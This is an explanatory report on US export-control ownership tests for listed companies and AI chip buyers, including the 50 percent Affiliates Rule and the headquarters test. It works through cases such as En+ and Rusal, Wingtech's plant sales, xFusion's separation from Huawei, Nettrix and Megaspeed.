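Exporters often can't add up ownership stakes because even a registry that names a company's shareholders may not list the size of their stakes. To address this, BIS added Red Flag 29 to its published list of warning signs.

An exporter who knows that a foreign customer has a listed shareholder must find out how large the stake is. If it can't, it must apply for a licence as though the customer were subject to the shareholder's restrictions, unless an exception covers the sale. The application has to name the listed owners, describe the search and explain why it failed. If BIS then finds that the stake is below half, it returns the application, noting that no licence is needed. The customer has to wait in the meantime, so one whose listed shareholder owns only 10 percent has a strong reason to show the seller its share register.

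Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships without a licence to a company over the ownership threshold breaks the rule even if it did not know about the listed owner, though ignorance can reduce the penalty. BIS says exporters have an "affirmative responsibility" to know who owns the companies they deal with.

Careful firms may be at a disadvantage because, as Kaniecki and colleagues point out, a company's old screening records might count as knowledge. An exporter that noted in 2022 that a customer had a listed minority shareholder, when this had no legal effect, may have to halt its next sale until it knows the exact percentage that shareholder owns. A rival that kept no such notes could go ahead. Strict liability is meant to deter that kind of ignorance, but it does so only to the extent that officials later discover who the owner was.

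Red Flag 29 is suspended with the rest of the rule. Exporters must still look into BIS's older warning signs before they ship.

### Would the rule have reached Aivres?

The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres whatever percentage Inspur owned (Asia Times cites 33 percent), because Aivres is a Californian company and BIS states that the rule imposes no restrictions on American companies with listed owners.

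If Aivres were a foreign company, the share of it counted as owned by firms on the Entity List would depend on which report of Inspur Group's one-third stake is right. If Inspur Group owned a third of Aivres directly and no other firm on the list held shares, the count would be 33 percent. The rule would not apply, although an exporter would have reason to investigate. If the stake was in Aivres's parent, Inspur Electronic, as PC Gamer's version implies, it would have been too small for the rule to cover the parent, so the count for Aivres would have been zero until March 2025. BIS then added the parent to the Entity List by name, which would have raised the count to 100 percent with no change in ownership.

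Some reports, including Deutscher's, call Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but that doesn't settle the question, because journalists use the word for a wide range of holdings. The rule probably would not have stopped the Indonesian sale either, since no report names a listed company among Indosat's owners.

### How En+ and Rusal got under the line

The best-known case of a company restructuring to get below 50 percent involves the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. On 6 April 2018 the Treasury blocked him, his holding company En+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. Deripaska owned about 70 percent of En+, so the 50 percent rule would have covered it even if OFAC hadn't named it. En+ owned 48.13 percent of Rusal, which would not have been enough by itself to trigger the rule, but OFAC named Rusal separately as a company that En+ owned or controlled.

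Rusal was the largest aluminium producer outside China, and the metal's price jumped. The Treasury repeatedly postponed the date by which customers had to stop dealing with the company while it negotiated with En+. On 27 January 2019 the Treasury took En+ and Rusal off the list but left Deripaska on it.

Under the deal, his stake in En+ fell to 44.95 percent. Shares went to the Russian state bank VTB, a charitable foundation and the commodities trader Glencore, which swapped its Rusal shares for shares in En+. That swap raised En+'s holding in Rusal to 56.88 percent, but Deripaska's economic share of Rusal still fell from about 34 percent to about 26 percent because he owned less of En+. The Treasury also limited him to 35 percent of the votes in En+, with independent trustees voting his remaining shares, and required a mostly independent board and regular compliance reports.

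Many in Congress thought Deripaska had kept too much. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, and a similar motion in the Senate won 57 votes, three fewer than it needed. The New York Times reported that Deripaska, his foundation and people close to him would together still hold almost 57 percent of En+. The Treasury counted correctly under the rule as written, because the foundation and his relatives were not blocked and their shares did not count. Whether he had really lost control depended on how independently the trustees and directors behaved, which shareholding figures could not show.

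Such an arrangement can fail if another shareholder is later blocked. En+ bought back a stake of about 21 percent from the bank VTB in 2020, two years before the United States blocked VTB over the invasion of Ukraine. If VTB had still held its shares, the blocked owners' combined stake would have been about 66 percent, and En+ would have been blocked again.

En+ needed the Treasury's agreement because OFAC had listed it by name, so officials could demand voting limits and a new board. A company that the Affiliates Rule covers only through its owner's stake needs no such agreement. The restriction ends automatically when the listed firm's holding falls to 49 percent, and BIS doesn't have to approve the sale or be told about it. BIS can respond by listing the company itself, but it would first have to notice the sale.

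### The 25 percent test in the CHIPS Act

American law also has a stricter ownership test. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, on conditions known as guardrails. For ten years, a company that takes the money may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It may also have to repay the subsidy if it does joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern" or licenses such technology to one.

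The Commerce Department's 2023 rule on the guardrails counts a company as such an entity if the governments of those four countries, or companies based there, hold at least 25 percent of its voting rights, board seats or shares. Aivres would meet that threshold under either account of its ownership. Being incorporated in California would probably not have exempted it, because the definition also covers businesses that foreign entities own or control.

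Besides setting a different threshold, the CHIPS rule counts board seats, which are closer to actual control than shares are. It also counts every owner from the four countries, whereas the Affiliates Rule counts only owners on a government list. Such a broad test is practical because only a few dozen subsidised companies, all with large legal departments, have to apply it, and only to research partners and licensees. The Affiliates Rule applies to every sale by anyone in the world who sells goods under American export controls.

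### For and against a fixed percentage

The case for the Affiliates Rule rests on how quickly listed groups can form new companies. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership research, gives the example of Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese AI chip designer that BIS listed in 2023 along with more than half a dozen related companies. Biren then formed two subsidiaries, which the listing did not cover because they did not exist when BIS wrote it. Under the rule, a new majority-owned foreign subsidiary would face the restrictions from its first day.

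With a fixed percentage, exporters can also get a definite answer when ownership figures are available, and many already look for those figures to comply with Treasury's rule. BIS expected this experience to make the new test cheaper to adopt than one with a different threshold.

A test of control would cover more companies than an ownership threshold, but it is much harder to apply. British sanctions law uses both. In a 2023 case involving the Mints family, the English Court of Appeal remarked that, on the law's plain wording, President Putin might control every company in Russia. The British government had to issue guidance saying that it did not presume this. Exporters would struggle to apply a test that could plausibly cover an entire economy. BIS has nonetheless used a control test where it thinks the stakes justify it. The customer checks in its November 2026 rule cover "ownership or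 control", with no 50 percent threshold.

An owner with 49 percent of a company falls below the 50 percent threshold, but usually runs the company if the other shareholders are small and scattered. With the right agreement, a smaller stake can be enough. If Ostrell's Mexican partner were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would not cover the Monterrey plant, even though the partner would be choosing its manager. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* summarises BIS's published answers, which confirm that only ownership triggers the rule and that signs of control are red flags to investigate.

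Critics say the rule covers too much. A listed conglomerate may own a hotel chain or a food business with no conceivable military use, and the rule restricts those too unless they win an exemption from the committee that runs the list. The most widely repeated independent estimate, from the ownership-data company WireScreen, is that the rule raises the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300, those listed by name, to about 20,000. WireScreen sells the kind of research that the rule makes necessary, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that total would be more than seven times the number listed by name.

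BIS's own forecast was much smaller, at 245 more licence applications a year and 35 more requests for exemption. At its standard 29.4 minutes per application, the 245 would take all exporters together about 120 hours a year to fill in. That excludes nearly all the work, which is tracing the shareholders of customers that turn out to be unrestricted. BIS may also have forecast few applications because it expected most sellers to drop a doubtful customer rather than apply, particularly since many entries carry a presumption of refusal. In that case, the number of applications would greatly understate how much the rule restricts trade.

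BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. At 25 percent, a stake like the one reported in Aivres would count if the company were foreign, and owners would have to give up much more of the business to get under the threshold. But under the light-switch method, a low threshold would also cover companies in which a listed firm has only a small economic share. If a listed firm owned a quarter of company A, and A owned a quarter of company B, the rule would cover B even though the listed firm's economic share of it was just over 6 percent. One more link in the chain would cut that share to under 2 percent. If BIS lowered the threshold, it would probably also have to change how it counts chains. It can still list a particular company by name when there is evidence against it, however few of its shares a listed firm owns.

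## Spin-offs and factory sales that create unlisted successors

A listed company can bring a subsidiary under the Affiliates Rule's threshold by selling down to 49 percent, or it can sell the business outright. After an outright sale, no ownership test connects the two companies, however low its threshold, even if the same engineers keep making the same product. If the engineers instead resign and start their own company, there is no sale to trace.

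### How a business leaves a listed company

A factory can keep running after its owner is put on the Entity List, but American suppliers often stop delivering or wait for licences, and customers with deadlines take their orders elsewhere. The business then loses value for as long as the listed company keeps it. An unlisted buyer can order parts again, so the business is worth more to the buyer than to its owner. Both sides therefore have a reason to make a deal quickly, even if neither wants to get round the controls.

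Whether the restriction carries over to the new owner depends on the legal form of the deal. In a share sale, the buyer acquires the subsidiary that holds the factory, along with any listing of that subsidiary. In an asset sale, like Ostrell's sale of its Braga plant, the restriction stays with the seller. When staff leave to found a new firm, the listed company may keep all its machines, and there may be no contract recording what they took.

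### Wingtech sells its assembly plants

Wingtech owned the chip maker Nexperia and assembled phones and other electronics for well-known brands. BIS added it to the Entity List on 2 December 2024. According to *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), BIS listed Wingtech because it was helping the Chinese government acquire foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking capability and move them to China, not because it assembled phones. BIS listed two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, on the same grounds.

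According to DigiTimes, the listing still disrupted the assembly business's orders, purchasing and projects, including work for Apple, and Wingtech came to see a sale as necessary to avoid a collapse in revenue. On 31 December, 29 days after the listing, it signed a letter of intent with Luxshare, a large Apple supplier. The letter covered nine subsidiaries and some other assets, according to Fangda, the law firm that advised Wingtech.

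According to Luxshare's draft prospectus for a share offering in Hong Kong, the company agreed on 23 January 2025 to buy three subsidiaries for about RMB 676 million and completed the purchase three days later. It also took on about RMB 1.08 billion that those companies owed to the Wingtech group. In March it agreed to buy most of the remaining consumer electronics business for about RMB 4.39 billion, and it completed that purchase on 16 September.

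The Affiliates Rule took effect thirteen days later and would have covered these companies if Wingtech had still owned them. The parties had signed the sale agreement in March, so the timing was probably luck.

Luxshare has renamed at least five of the companies it bought from Wingtech. Huangshi Wingtech Communications is now Huangshi Zhitong, which resembles neither company's name. Two others, in Indonesia and Hong Kong, still appear in the prospectus under the Wingtech name. BIS's entry for Wingtech lists one alias, "WINGTECH", and eight addresses, including some in Huangshi, Jiaxing and Shenzhen, where Luxshare now owns former Wingtech companies. A search by name or address could therefore flag a factory that Wingtech no longer owns, whereas the risk with Aivres was that a search would find nothing.

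The sale did no harm in terms of BIS's stated reason for listing Wingtech, because the assembly plants had little to do with buying foreign chip makers. But it brought Wingtech about RMB 5 billion, and ThePrint reports that the company planned to concentrate its resources on semiconductors, the part of the group that BIS was worried about.

### Huawei's server business becomes xFusion

Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019. By 2021 it had two lines of servers, one built around its own Kunpeng and Ascend chips and the other around x86 processors, the standard type made by Intel and AMD. The listing cut off the supply of x86 processors. Bloomberg reported that year, in an article carried by TechCentral, that Huawei was in advanced talks to sell the x86 business. A leading bidder was Henan Information Industry Investment, a state-owned firm that already partnered with Huawei's server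 business.

Huawei set up xFusion Digital Technologies on 13 September 2021. On 5 November it transferred all of xFusion's shares to Henan Chaojuneng, a company that investors backed by Henan province had formed for the purpose, according to a column on the Chinese portal ifeng (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sells key server business as US sanctions continue* (2021) instead names Henan Information Industry Investment, part of the provincial finance department, as the new main shareholder. That company is probably further up the same ownership chain.

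The staff, patents, products and customers all moved to xFusion, according to a second ifeng column (2026), which draws on xFusion's prospectus. At the time, the business had 11.2 percent of the Chinese server market, the third-largest share. Production moved to a new site in Zhengzhou, where xFusion's first server came off the line within 55 days. Almost everything except the building therefore moved to xFusion, the reverse of the plant sale in Braga.

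xFusion had revenue of RMB 58.2 billion in 2025, about half of it from AI servers, and its 14.2 percent of the Chinese market put it second to Inspur. On 12 November 2026 it cleared the Shenzhen exchange's review for a flotation that should raise RMB 8 billion, about $1.2 billion, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI server maker xFusion clears review for $1.5b Shenzhen IPO* (2026).

Coverage of xFusion's flotation does not mention the company being on the Entity List. It buys chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Chinese makers, according to the journalist Gao (2026). The headquarters test restricts its access to NVIDIA's most powerful chips whether or not it is listed, so staying off the list matters mostly for buying less powerful goods, such as the ordinary server processors that Huawei could no longer get.

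### Nettrix and its former colleagues at Sugon

BIS listed Sugon, a maker of high-performance servers, in June 2019 for building supercomputers that military customers used. Some of its former executives then formed Nettrix. Within six months Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, which summarises an August 2024 New York Times investigation. NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft legally did business with Nettrix.

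A company rarely grows that big in six months from nothing, so the founders probably brought customers and know-how with them, but that doesn't show Sugon controlled the new firm. Experienced managers can raise money and win orders on their own reputations, and Sugon's listing had left many server buyers looking for another supplier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025, together with Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. BIS said it listed all four because they had helped to develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, the fastest class of machine, and had provided "significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon". In its explanation, BIS did not mention who had founded Nettrix. It also didn't break down the four companies' roles, so it is unclear how much of the manufacturing Nettrix did.

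If BIS is right about the second reason, capacity outside Sugon was still serving Sugon, and the separation had not achieved the purpose of the 2019 listing. BIS listed Nettrix five years and nine months after it listed Sugon, and nearly eight months after the New York Times report.

### Chip plants linked to Huawei

Huawei also has links to makers of chips and chipmaking machines that don't carry its name. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, had warned its members about a network of chip plants that Huawei was buying or building under other companies' names. In March 2024 Bloomberg named three chip makers that American officials were considering for the Entity List: Si'En in Qingdao, and SwaySure and Pensun (an alias of Pengxinxu) in Shenzhen.

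BIS listed all three on 2 December 2024, in the same rule as Wingtech, fifteen months after the first report and more than eight months after the second. It had moved faster with another Shenzhen chip maker, PXW, which it listed in December 2022, two months after Bloomberg reported that a former Huawei executive ran the company and that Huawei planned to buy most of its output. The reason the later cases took so much longer is not public. Until they were listed, the three plants could still buy equipment that the general rules on advanced chipmaking didn't restrict.

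BIS also listed seven other companies for their links to Huawei, including the toolmaker SiCarrier. Its stated ground for listing the ten was a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced chips in China, so it did not need to establish that Huawei owned any of them. The entries do contain evidence of close ties. SwaySure and Pengxinxu share an address, floors 54 to 56 of one building in Shenzhen. SiCarrier's aliases include "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department", which sounds like a unit inside Huawei rather than a supplier to it.

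BIS also gave Si'En, SwaySure and Pengxinxu a marking that extends the restrictions to certain chipmaking equipment made outside the United States. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts sixteen entities with this marking, including PXW.

### Telling a real separation from a nominal one

A sale to an unlisted successor can be the result the listing was meant to produce rather than a way to disguise control. If the restrictions on Huawei were meant to keep it from profiting from American processors, then forcing it out of the x86 server business was a success. Restricting the buyer too gives the next listed company less reason to sell, and it punishes employees who have left a company the government didn't want them to work for.

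On the other hand, if the purpose was to limit what China's server industry can build, a sale to another Chinese owner changes little. Zhang (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the xFusion transfer as a way for Huawei to avoid having its supplies cut off. That is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the transfer was genuine, since a company that can't get parts has good reason to make a genuine sale.

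Six kinds of evidence help separate the two, some much more informative than others. Shared staff is the easiest to find but one of the weakest, because the buyer of any working business wants to keep the people who run it. A factory also normally stays in the same premises after a sale. It is harder to explain why two supposedly unrelated companies, such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, share an office.

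If the seller lends the buyer the purchase price or guarantees its debts, the seller still carries the risk of the business. A seller that keeps the patents and licenses them to the new company can also influence it by threatening to withdraw the licence. A buy-back option would be strong evidence against a real separation, since the seller could take the business back once the restrictions ended. Sale contracts are rarely public, so the absence of reports about such an option proves little.

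Evidence about the new company's customers is usually the most informative. If the company supplies its listed predecessor, or the customers that led BIS to list the predecessor, the original concern remains regardless of who owns the shares.

| Evidence | Wingtech's plants under Luxshare | xFusion | Nettrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Went with the subsidiaries | The whole team came from Huawei | Former Sugon executives founded it |
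| Premises | Probably the same plants | New production line in Zhengzhou | Unclear |
| Financing | Luxshare paid from outside the Wingtech group | Henan province, then dozens of other investors | Unclear |
| Technology rights | Went with the subsidiaries | Patents moved to xFusion | Unclear |
| Customers | Included Apple, already a Luxshare customer | Now mostly internet companies | BIS says its group of four supplied capacity to Sugon |
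| Buy-back terms | None reported | None reported | No sale reported |

Wingtech's sale to Luxshare is the clearest case of a real separation. Luxshare is a large company with its own business, it paid a price based on audited net assets, and Luxshare's prospectus describes Wingtech as an independent third party. DigiTimes reported in February 2026 that Luxshare had gone to arbitration to get out of buying Wingtech's Indian assets, with about RMB 160 million still unpaid. Luxshare argued that seizures or freezes in India had blocked the transfer. The companies would be unlikely to have this legal dispute if the sale were a sham.

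xFusion looks like a real change of ownership that left close commercial ties in place. All seven of its senior executives came from Huawei, though a former Henan city official became chairman in November 2025. Henan's money was plainly at risk. The controlling shareholder lent xFusion RMB 3 billion in 2022 and waived RMB 2.25 billion of it in 2023, according to Gao. Before the flotation, investors owned by the province held more than 35 percent, the investment arm of China Mobile held 13.76 percent, and staff held almost 8 percent. None of the published accounts gives Huawei a stake.

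xFusion itself insists on the separation. On its support website, xFusion tells owners of older Huawei servers that it will maintain them but that this does not make it "related to Huawei". The company has an obvious interest in that position. The Shenzhen exchange had reasons of its own to check, and its three rounds of questions covered xFusion's history and the independence of its business. The exchange was protecting investors, however, and was not trying to find out whether American controls should apply.

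The strongest evidence of a continuing link between Huawei and xFusion is that xFusion sells more Ascend products than any other Huawei partner. At the end of July 2026, systems built on Chinese chips made up nearly three-quarters of its order book by value. Huawei therefore has a large outlet for its processors in a company it no longer owns. But any server maker could sell Ascend machines, and with American chips restricted, many Chinese customers want them. Huawei has influence as an important supplier to xFusion, but this falls well short of control.

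Nettrix has the least public evidence on ownership and the worst on conduct. The case for treating it as a continuation of Sugon rests almost entirely on BIS's finding about manufacturing, and BIS did not publish the facts behind it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Nettrix was a disguised part of Sugon or an independent contractor that sold capacity to a former employer.

### What successor liability does

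Under the doctrine of successor liability in American export law, the government can penalise an acquirer for violations that the acquired company committed before the deal, as M&Lawyer's *Buyer Beware* (2007) explains. This is unsurprising in a share purchase, because the company that broke the law still exists and still owes the penalty, but asset purchases are more difficult.

Under the traditional rule, someone who buys only a company's assets does not take on its liabilities. ACC Docket's *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues* notes that the rule has four exceptions. As usually stated, they apply when the buyer agrees to take on the liabilities, the deal is in effect a merger, the buyer is merely the seller continuing under another identity, or the sale is meant to escape the liabilities.

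In 1997 Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company in St. Louis, bought the business of Research Biochemicals, which had been exporting toxins without licences. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, charged Sigma-Aldrich "as successor of the business". Its charging letter listed 264 unlicensed exports between March 1996 and April 1997 to countries including Germany, France and Japan. It also alleged false statements and missing records, for a total of 366 charges. The unlicensed shipments continued for more than a year after the purchase, according to FreightWaves' *Biological Toxins Shipper Pays $1.76 Million for Export Violations*.

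Sigma-Aldrich disputed its liability for the earlier violations, but in 2002 an administrative law judge, who decides cases within the executive branch, ruled that it could be liable. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, he relied partly on an 1873 statute under which "company" can include a company's successors, and partly on "substantial continuity" between the business before and after the sale. Under this reasoning, even an innocent buyer of assets can be liable for an unrelated seller's violations.

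Sigma-Aldrich settled in November 2002 for $1.76 million, which also covered the shipments after the purchase. Because of the settlement, no federal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported at the time that BIS called the outcome a precedent and that the company's lawyer, Stanley Marcuss, disputed this. Lawyers have nonetheless treated the case as a warning, and buyers now routinely examine a target's export history.

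The continuity test depends on much the same facts that matter for Nettrix and xFusion, such as whether staff, products and customers stayed the same. But a finding of continuity leads only to penalties for past violations. It doesn't add the buyer to the Entity List or require anyone to get a licence before shipping to it.

The buyer may also have no violation to inherit, because BIS can list a company for conduct that breaks no export rule. It listed Wingtech for helping to acquire foreign chip makers, which is not an export offence, so Luxshare could have bought every Wingtech plant without taking on any liability from the listing. If Wingtech had also broken export rules, Luxshare might have been liable for those violations, but suppliers could still have shipped to the plants under their new names.

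BIS has a somewhat stronger tool when it bans a violator from dealing in American exports altogether. It can extend the ban, called a denial order, to people and companies related to the violator to prevent evasion.

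## Ultimate parents and beneficial ownership registers

Sellers of advanced AI chips need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A sale like xFusion's doesn't change the result of this headquarters test, because the new owners are also Chinese. To apply the test, sellers have to identify the ultimate parent, and for many private companies no public record shows it.

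### How the headquarters test developed

BIS's first AI chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the goods were going. Sellers needed a licence to ship to China, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could order the same chips and use them there. BIS closed this gap with a headquarters test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023.

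The rule also required licences for shipments to many more countries. For most of them, BIS would presume that it should approve an application unless the buyer's ultimate parent was in an embargoed country. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), published that December, counted 21 embargoed countries besides China. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but the rules name Macau separately.

Using headquarters instead of the place of incorporation made sense. The ultimate parents of Alibaba and several other Chinese internet groups are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on incorporation would have missed them. But a group can also move its headquarters, and it may be hard to tell whether the people who run it have moved too.

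In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most powerful chips almost anywhere. The rule moved the headquarters test for those chips into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the headquarters test still applied.

BIS answered a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and so had applied throughout. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises companies that had read the 2025 announcement as a wider relaxation to review their recent sales. Someone who sold chips to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary during those twelve months may have broken the rules without realising it. However, BIS told genuine data centre operators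 that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The test had a large gap because it covered chips that a Chinese company bought but not chips it rented. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated that position in 2014. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, even though it could not have bought the same chips for its own office there.

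A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) made applicants for certain chip licences list remote users with an ultimate parent in any of eight places, including China, Macau and Russia. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to put remote access under export controls, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January but was still pending in the Senate in September, according to Asia Times. One supporter, the Republican senator Dave McCormick, argued that existing law gave BIS no authority to require a licence for remote access.

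BIS's interim final rule of 19 November 2026 avoids that problem by controlling the chips in the data centre. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. BIS decides these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. This is a big exemption because Chinese internet companies use so much computing power for these systems.

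"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

It takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. The Blackwell chips used in 72-chip racks each have a TPP of roughly 40,000, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, are enough. The 32 racks that Aivres sold to Indosat in Indonesia have a combined TPP of about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold.

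Splitting a large customer between buildings does not necessarily keep an operator below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the count includes all "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence if it crosses the threshold. Operators already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a court may eventually have to decide how far a control on chips can govern their later use.

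When nobody can identify a customer's parent, the rule's effect depends on the country. In most of Europe, including Portugal, a seller has to rule out a parent in an embargoed country, and can usually ship if it finds nothing suspicious. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the seller needs a licence unless it can show that the exclusion for American-headquartered groups applies.

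The American exclusion covers companies headquartered in the United States as well as those with an American parent, so on its face a Californian subsidiary of a Shanghai group could use it for a data centre in Malaysia. The subsidiary would still need a licence under the headquarters test, so the exclusion would not help it much.

### Split shares and individual owners

The headquarters test works well for a corporate group with one company at the top, but many companies belong to no such group. BIS's May guidance does not define "ultimate parent" or give an ownership percentage at which one company becomes the parent of another.

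Suppose Tejo Compute, a fictional company in Lisbon, wants to buy AI chips for a data centre there. Portugal is not one of the destinations that require an export licence by themselves, so whether the sale needs one depends on who owns Tejo.

| Who owns Tejo Compute | Company at the top of the chain | Licence needed under the headquarters test? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company, 100% | The Shanghai company | Yes |
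| A Singapore company, 100%, which belongs to the Shanghai company | The Shanghai company | Yes |
| Three unrelated Shanghai companies, 30% each, and a Portuguese investor, 10% | None, or none obvious | Unclear |
| A woman who lives in Shanghai, 100% | Tejo Compute itself | Probably not |
| A Singapore company, 100%, which belongs to the same woman | The Singapore company | Probably not |

In the third row, three Shanghai companies together own 90 percent of Tejo, but none has a majority. The Affiliates Rule would add their stakes together if BIS had listed all three. The guidance on the headquarters test has no similar instruction, so a seller could reasonably either conclude that Tejo has no ultimate parent or decide not to risk the sale. Inspur's reported one-third stake in Aivres raises the same problem.

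The last two rows depend on the meaning of "company". BIS's guidance refers to an "ultimate parent company", and a person is not a company and has no headquarters. An official could argue that a business whose only decision-maker lives in Shanghai is headquartered there, whatever address it lists. That argument is reasonable given the rule's purpose, but it would be a shaky basis for a prosecution.

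The November rule partly closes this gap. Its customer checks extend to ownership or control by "persons in" the embargoed countries, a term that in export law can include individuals. A seller that checks properly should now find the woman in Shanghai. But the licence requirement still depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it isn't clear what the seller has to do after finding her, beyond asking more questions.

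### Megaspeed's changing owners

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) uses Singapore's company records to trace the history of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It was incorporated in September 2015 as 7Road International, the offshore unit of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. In March 2023 it was renamed Megaspeed, and its shares passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from that March until November. In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, took over all of Megaspeed's shares. A Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, is the sole director of both companies.

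The company remained the same legal person throughout, with one registration number, so anyone tracking it by number could have followed it through the renaming and both transfers. Its ownership is harder to trace. The headquarters test came into force in the month that Swiftdata became the owner, three weeks after BIS published it. If 7Road had still owned the company, the seller would have needed a licence for every advanced chip. With Swiftdata as the parent, the ownership chain in the public records stops in Singapore. The timing could be a coincidence, and nothing published so far explains the transfer.

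By then Megaspeed was becoming one of NVIDIA's most important customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware through its affiliates between its founding under the new name and November 2025, making it the region's largest buyer. A September report by the research group C4ADS (2026) gives the same total for 2022 to 2025 and attributes the ranking to the press. The two figures may well come from the same count, so they don't confirm each other.

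C4ADS also looked at who was behind Megaspeed and described a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. It used Megaspeed as its example of how opaque ownership can help restricted chips reach Chinese users. The quoted wording leaves open both whether the ties exist and what they are. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, the sales needed licences, but an owner having once worked in China would have no legal effect.

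The American investigation began well before the publicity. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an inquiry into possible export violations in 2024 and asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, a visit to see whether exported goods are where they should be. They interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call Megaspeed's chief executive.

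This was nineteen months after she had stopped being a director. A chief executive need not sit on the board, so anyone relying on the list of directors would have missed the person running the company. Megaspeed later said that she left on 30 August 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation* (2026) describes her as the controlling shareholder. The company records that Liang cites show Swiftdata as the only shareholder, though she might have control through Swiftdata or an arrangement with its owners.

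The statement came out on 16 November 2026, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang. NVIDIA's board reinstated him within two weeks. The scandal explains why two departments commented on a continuing investigation, which they rarely do, but it is not evidence of who owns Megaspeed or where its chips went. The statement confirms that the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation and refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but it announces no charges. Singapore is running its own inquiry.

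On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They include Swiftdata, Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the entries for the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies have "7Road International" as an alias, so a search for the old name will now find them. PT Megaspeed International is listed under Malaysia, but "PT" is a prefix for Indonesian companies, so an exporter might want to check which country it is in.

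BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that a diversion had taken place, and a listing doesn't require one. ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws. Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

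*MegaSpeed*, a short entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in a ranking of cloud companies, separately alleges that Alibaba is Megaspeed's primary customer. The three follow data centre construction closely, but the entry gives no evidence for the claim, and they could not get access to Megaspeed's service to test it. The Straits Times traced a financing arrangement between Apex and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy NVIDIA servers. The arrangement is evidence of a close business relationship, but it doesn't show that any chips left Malaysia, where renting them to Alibaba would probably have been lawful until November 2026.

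So the suspicion of smuggling and the question of ownership are independent. If chips went to China without a licence, someone broke the law, whoever owned Swiftdata. And if a company in China secretly controlled Swiftdata, the sales needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Investigators can settle the smuggling question by finding the chips, but to settle the ownership question they need to know who controls Swiftdata, and the Singapore register that should contain that name is closed to the public.

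### What a beneficial ownership register records

BIS warned exporters in 2025 about "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule*, 2025). An ordinary company register typically names a company's shareholders, which may be other companies, while a beneficial ownership register is supposed to name the people at the end of the ownership chain.

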